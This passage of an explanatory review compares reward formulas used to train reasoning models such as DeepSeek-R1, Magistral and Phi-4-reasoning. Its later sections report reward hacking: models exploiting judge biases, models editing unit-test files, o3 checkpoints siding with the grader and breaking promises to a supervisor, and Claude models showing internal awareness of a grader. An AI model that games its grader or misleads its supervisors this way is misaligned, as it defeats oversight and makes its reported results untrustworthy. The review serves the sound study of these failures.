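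A rubric reward can fail because the judge misapplies the rubric or because the rubric is incomplete. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates these two causes in medical training. With a weak judge, as *Checking the Checkers* reports, the share of newly credited criteria that the response didn't actually meet grew from 39% to 65%. There was no such trend with a strong judge. Three leading models also compared the model trained with the strong judge to its untrained version. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but the untrained one on 78.4% when they judged overall quality. The better judge corrected the scoring errors but couldn't supply the criteria missing from the rubric. The three models' overall preferences are also an imperfect measure of quality.

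Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave judges known biases in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. According to *Checking the Checkers*, models learned to exploit six of the eight biases after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. Models took longer to find biases that had less to do with the task. An agent that read the training logs without seeing the judge detected all six cases.

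To limit rubric exploitation, *Rubric Dropout* proposes leaving out a random selection of criteria at each step, so that the model never trains on the same rubric twice. It measures exploitation by scoring responses with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. A growing gap between their scores suggests that the model is learning what raises the training judge's score. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs the rubric before training starts.

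In another study in *Checking the Checkers*, trained models exploited judges of every size when the judges didn't reason before scoring. When the judges did reason, the trained model learned responses that also fooled the stronger judge used to evaluate it, and it won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark.

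## Reports from full-scale training runs

Most experiments described so far used models with 14 billion parameters or fewer. Developers of larger models also publish their reward formulas, often with a short account of what went wrong. They seldom test each reward separately, partly because of the cost. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, training R1-Zero, DeepSeek's first reasoning model, took 101,000 GPU-hours, or about $202,000 at rental prices. A second run with a smaller format reward would have cost about the same.

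### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released R1-Zero and R1 in January 2025 and later published a revised report on them in *Nature*. Both started from the same 671-billion-parameter base model. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning alone. It trained R1 in four stages: training on thousands of worked examples, reinforcement learning, training on about 800,000 selected examples, and a second stage of reinforcement learning.

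R1-Zero's reward was the sum of an accuracy reward and a format reward, with equal weights. The format reward required the model to put its reasoning between two tags. The introduction to *DeepSeek-R1* describes the reward as depending only on correctness, but the section on reward design gives the sum. DeepSeek used no learned rewards for reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit them in large-scale training.

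R1-Zero did not converge on the safe guess described earlier, even though equal reward weights like the ones it used can make that guess the better policy. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 steps, and its responses grew much longer.

A likely reason is that a model of this size soon learns to write two tags reliably, so format errors almost disappear and the format reward saturates. The run shows that equal weights can work for a strong model with a simple template, but not whether a weight of 0.1 would have worked better. The rewards also weren't the only influence on the result. Accuracy and response length both jumped when DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200.

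For R1, DeepSeek also used the language reward mentioned earlier:

language reward = words in the target language / all words

The language reward is the fraction of words in the reasoning that are in the target language. If 900 of 1,000 words are, the response gains 0.9. DeepSeek added this reward directly to the total for both reasoning tasks and general requests.

DeepSeek tested the language reward on a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned from R1's outputs. Language consistency stayed stable during training with the reward and steadily declined without it. The reward made little difference to accuracy in mathematics but slightly worsened coding performance. DeepSeek kept it despite this because people prefer reasoning they can read. The comparison isolates the reward, but only on a model about a hundredth the size of R1, so the reward's effect on R1's own performance is unknown.

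The language-consistency reward may have worked partly because GRPO magnifies small differences between right answers. DeepSeek sampled sixteen responses per question. If all sixteen are right and well formatted, but one has 2% of its words in another language, that response loses only 0.02 in reward yet gets an advantage of −3.87.

### DeepSeek's case of reward hacking

For general requests, DeepSeek trained one reward model to score helpfulness and another to score safety. To build the helpfulness data, it used its earlier model DeepSeek-V3 to compare each pair of responses four times, with the responses in random order, and kept 66,000 pairs with a clear difference in score. It also made the preferred and rejected responses similar in length overall, to discourage a preference for long answers. The helpfulness model scored only the final summary, while the safety model scored the whole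 response.

The second stage of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps, but DeepSeek used general requests and preference rewards only in the last 400 because it had found that longer training with these rewards could lead to reward hacking. A graph in *DeepSeek-R1* shows the reward rising while performance falls on Codeforces, a set of programming contest problems.

DeepSeek explains that a model can exploit systematic biases in a reward model. If that happened here, the precautions against length and order bias weren't enough. But Codeforces measures programming, so some of the decline may have come from training on general requests instead of programming. A run with the same requests and no helpfulness reward would help separate the two possible causes.

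DeepSeek limited the model's exposure to the risky reward, much as the Kimi k1.5 team delayed its length penalty. The 400-step figure comes from one model and one set of scorers, and is not a tested limit that other developers can copy.

### Format as a gate

In *Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on its first reasoning models, a response that violates the required template gets a total reward of 0. A response that follows the template gets 0.1, plus 0.9 if its answer is right. Code counts as right only if it passes all of 20 randomly chosen tests. The response gets another 0.1 if its reasoning and answer are in the same language as the problem, and it loses up to 0.1 as it approaches the length limit. A right answer that follows the template therefore scores between 0.9 and 1.1, while a wrong one scores at most 0.2.

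Mistral subtracts the group's mean reward but divides by the standard deviation of the whole minibatch, the set of responses used for one update. Suppose again that all sixteen answers in a group are right but one mixes languages. That answer loses 0.1, which gives it an advantage of −0.09 before the division. A wrong answer in a half-correct group gets −0.45, also before the division. The language error therefore counts about a fifth as much as the wrong answer. Under ordinary GRPO, it would count almost four times as much as the wrong answer.

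Mistral compared this method with dividing by each group's standard deviation and with not dividing at all, and found no significant difference in test results or in the growth of response length. This can be consistent with the calculations in earlier sections, because those effects are largest when all the answers in a group are right or all are wrong. Mistral had removed problems that a model never solved or solved too easily, which helped reduce its mathematics set from 699,000 problems to 38,000. Its format and language rewards are also easy to earn, so they may rarely have varied after the early steps.

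Mistral also tested partial credit for code on a 24-billion-parameter model, replacing the all-or-nothing reward with the share of tests that the program passed. More groups had varying rewards, so training discarded only a third as much data. But after 250 steps, the model scored 2% lower on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and its responses had lengthened more slowly. Mistral suspects that partial credit reinforced some wrong solutions, though the difference in score is small enough that it could also be due to chance.

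Mistral didn't publish a similar test of the language reward. In preliminary runs without language constraints, responses often mixed English, Chinese and Russian. Mistral then translated 10% of its English problems into six other languages and added the reward. *Magistral* reports that these changes kept the model responding in the user's language while maintaining its reasoning performance.

The finished model scored 4.3 to 9.9 points lower on translated versions of AIME 2024 than on the English one. Mistral suggests that the language constraint may be responsible, but the language reward is unlikely to be the main cause because the original model showed a roughly similar drop.

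### Format faults that override the answer

Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a model with 14 billion parameters, has a reward that depends heavily on length. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) gives the formula as

R = (8/13) × accuracy score + (1/13) × repetition penalty

A correct answer gets an accuracy score of 1 if the response is no longer than 25,600 tokens. Beyond that length, the score falls, reaching 0.5 at the limit of 31,744 tokens. A wrong answer's score rises from −1 to −0.5 as the response grows to 3,702 tokens, then stays at −0.5. The repetition penalty increases when a response keeps repeating the same five-word sequences. GRPO cancels any factor shared by all the rewards, so the weights on the accuracy score and repetition penalty are equivalent to 8 and 1.

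Penalties for certain format faults replace the accuracy score. A response with missing or misused reasoning tags gets −1, and one that never finishes gets −0.5. A right answer with faulty tags therefore scores lower than a long wrong answer with correct tags. In a group of eight with four right answers, three long wrong ones and one right answer with faulty tags, the advantages are +0.98, −0.83 and −1.44 respectively, without repetition or other length adjustments.

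A penalty of this kind made training collapse when Zeng and colleagues used it on a Llama base model. Microsoft's model had already learned from more than 1.4 million examples with separate reasoning and answer sections, so it would have triggered the penalty much less often. The reward is also more lenient about the box around the final answer, because a language model checks the answer if the box is missing.

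During training, wrong answers lengthened faster than right ones. Microsoft attributes this to the higher reward for long wrong answers. However, that incentive ends at 3,702 tokens, so it can't directly explain growth beyond that point. Microsoft also kept GRPO's division by response length, which may have contributed.

Accuracy on the AIME 2025 mathematics problems, averaged over 50 evaluations, rose from 63.1% to 78.0% after 90 steps of reinforcement learning. But Microsoft didn't compare different rewards, so it is unclear how much the length adjustments, the repetition penalty or the format rule contributed.

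### Accuracy multiplied by format

Rastogi, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Aryabhata 2*, chose a product instead of a sum. They work for PhysicsWallah, an Indian education company, and trained OpenAI's open 20-billion-parameter model GPT-OSS to solve problems from competitive entrance exams. Their reward is

R = accuracy × format

A correct answer gets an accuracy score of 1. On some multiple-choice questions, a response that gives the text of the correct option but not its label gets 0.5.

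The format score is itself the product of two factors. The first rises in steps with the length of the explanation after the reasoning, from 0 for fewer than 100 characters to 1 for at least 500. The second is 1 if the explanation makes up 30 to 70% of the whole output, and falls towards 0 outside that range. Rastogi and colleagues designed the format score after early runs that rewarded only accuracy. In those runs, the model often gave its answer without explaining it to the student. In other cases, its reasoning became very long or went in circles.

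The second factor can also act as a strong length penalty. A correct answer with 9,000 characters of reasoning and 1,000 characters of explanation earns only 0.33, because the explanation is 10% of the output. To earn the full reward, the model would have to cut its reasoning to about 2,300 characters or expand its explanation to about 3,900. The finished model used up to 64% fewer tokens than the original. The format score may be partly responsible, although training also limited responses to about 4,000 tokens.

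The product's main drawback is that it can't teach formatting when every answer is wrong, and the order of training reduces this problem. The first 300 steps use questions that the original model answered correctly in all four attempts, so the model being trained can learn the format there. The next 5,000 or so use questions the original model sometimes answered correctly. The last 700 use questions it failed in all four attempts, with groups of 64 to 128 responses to make a correct answer more likely.

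Verma also recommends multiplying the two rewards. Neither source reports a matched run that adds them instead, so whether multiplying works better remains untested here. The Aryabhata 2 run also used only two processors and trained only 0.15% of the model's parameters.

### Two recipes for agents

The reward for a search agent in *CAS* (2026) has only five possible totals. A right answer earns 1 in a valid format and 0.8 otherwise. A wrong answer earns 0.2 in a valid format, 0.1 if only the answer tags are in place, and 0 otherwise. Apart from the 0.1, these are the same totals as in Jin and colleagues' weighted sum with λ = 0.2. *CAS* presents the deduction for badly formatted right answers as a protection against reward hacking, but it works the same way as an ordinary format reward.

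*No Reset* (2026) describes a larger run that updated a full model on 32 nodes of Nvidia H200 processors. The agent carries out a series of tasks in which earlier actions can affect later ones, so the reward for each task also includes the average reward from later tasks in the series. An action that completes one task but spoils the next can lose some of its reward. The run used no length penalty and did not divide by a standard deviation. Instead, it adjusted the weight of each token to keep responses from growing too long.

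### Comparing the recipes

The table covers the runs with the most complete accounts of their rewards.

| Model and source | Rewards and weights | How they combine | Standard deviation used | Reported tests of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, *DeepSeek-R1* | Accuracy and format, equal weights | Sum | Each group's | None |
| R1, *DeepSeek-R1* | R1-Zero's rewards for reasoning tasks, learned scores and format for general requests, share of target-language words for both | Sum | Each group's | Language reward on and off, on a 7B model |
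| Magistral, *Magistral* | Format 0.1, correctness 0.9, language 0.1, length down to −0.1 | Sum, but 0 for any format violation | The minibatch's | Partial credit for code, three kinds of normalisation |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* | Accuracy adjusted for length 8/13, repetition penalty 1/13 | Sum, but format faults replace the accuracy score | Each group's | None |
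| Aryabhata 2, Rastogi and colleagues | Accuracy from 0 to 1, format from 0 to 1 | Product | None | Early runs with accuracy alone, described without figures |

The next table compares the rewards these recipes and the search agent's recipe give to four kinds of response, excluding adjustments for language, repetition and excessive length. For R1-Zero, the accuracy and format rewards are assumed to be 1 each. For Phi-4-reasoning-plus, the table shows the accuracy score before weighting, and wrong answers are assumed to be longer than 3,702 tokens. For both models, "badly formatted" means faulty reasoning tags.

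| Recipe | Right, well formatted | Right, badly formatted | Wrong, well formatted | Wrong, badly formatted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Magistral | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 1 | −1 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Aryabhata 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Search agent in *CAS* | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 or 0.1 |

The recipes differ most in how they score right answers in the wrong format. R1-Zero's gives them half the full reward, while Phi-4-reasoning-plus's gives them the lowest accuracy score. Both models improved greatly in mathematics. The choice may matter little once a model follows the template reliably, or each developer may have chosen a rule that suited its starting model but would have failed on others. The published runs don't show which explanation is right, because no developer tried another's rule on its own model.

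Other decisions make the comparison harder. As Magistral's training progressed, Mistral made the problems more difficult, raised the length at which the penalty begins from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens and cut the batch size to a quarter. Microsoft chose the Phi-4 checkpoint with the best score on AIME 2024, so that score probably overstates the model's ability, and AIME 2025 is the fairer test. These are reasonable ways to build a good model, but they make it impossible to isolate the effect of any one reward from the final score.

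Developers also decide which failures to publish. *Magistral* is unusual in having a section on approaches that didn't work, and DeepSeek published its case of reward hacking. Readers still can't tell how many reward formulas Mistral or DeepSeek tried and abandoned. The Phi-4 reward weights add up to 9/13 rather than 1, possibly because an earlier version had more terms, though the reward section describes only two. If developers mostly publish the formulas that worked, mixed rewards will look safer than they are.

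OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose even less about how they combine rewards when training their leading closed models, although they have published some findings about how their models behave during training.

### Whether models learn to follow the grader

A model can earn high rewards either by doing what its developers intend or by working out what the grader rewards and doing that, whether or not the developers would approve. The two kinds of model act alike as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., July 2026), a collaboration between OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, presents a way to tell them apart. It uses the term reward-seeking for a model's tendency to let its beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour.

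The method changes those beliefs and measures what happens. Python programmers, for example, can build a list with an ordinary loop or with a more compact expression called a comprehension. Højmark and colleagues made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one set of documents, the grader preferred comprehensions and users preferred loops. In the other set, the preferences were reversed. The measure is then

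gap = comprehension rate when the grader prefers them − comprehension rate when users prefer them

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The documents describe only what each party prefers, never what a model does, so the model can't simply imitate them. They also need to give the two parties opposite preferences, because when documents mentioned only one party's preference, models tended to infer that the others wanted the same thing.

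To check the method, the team trained three versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right party, but the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The team attributes this to weak training, since the original model already favoured the grader.

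They then tested four checkpoints from the reinforcement learning of o3, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model. This training aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. Gaps between pairs without the grader changed much less. A general improvement in absorbing the documents should have affected those pairs too, so it is a poor explanation for the rise. The increase was clear on short Python problems, but results were mixed on two of the other sets.

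A second experiment put honesty in conflict with finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool it needed for the task. In one version of the documents, the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and in the other, the grader rewarded honesty while the leadership wanted the task completed. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

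| Checkpoint | Grader rewards task completion | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint had broken its promise about as often before reading any documents, so the first version of the documents didn't make it less honest. Its behavior changed a lot when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty, so its honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. A second task, in which the model could falsify reports, produced a similar pattern.

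These results come from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The extra training on documents could also have changed more than the intended beliefs. Højmark and colleagues did not compare reward mixtures, so the study can't show whether adding a format or length reward makes a model attend more to its grader. It shows only that reward-seeking increased while OpenAI trained this model for capabilities.

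The evidence is better on the effect of a reward with a loophole. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained two models on programming tasks scored by unit tests, and both learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problems. Højmark and colleagues compared them with the original models on short Python problems. For gpt-oss-120b, the average gap in favour of the grader's preference for comprehensions was 33 percentage points before this training and 86 after it. For Kimi K2.5, a model from Moonshot AI, it rose from 2 to 15. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models seem to have learned something more general than how to edit tests.

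Anthropic has found related signs in its own models, according to the same study. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity indicated awareness of a grader, although the prompt didn't mention grading and the model didn't write about it. In Claude Fable 5, internal signals differed between tasks that were easier to exploit and those that were harder, and the difference grew during training. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its training reward fell, which suggests that some of the reward depended on that representation.

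Penalising misconduct that a monitor detects may likewise teach a model what the monitor flags without making the model behave better when unobserved. Højmark and colleagues suggest repeating their measurement during training. If a model suddenly begins to side more with the grader, the reward may be encouraging behaviour that the developers don't want. Højmark and colleagues have not yet tested whether this would reveal a faulty reward early enough to fix it.
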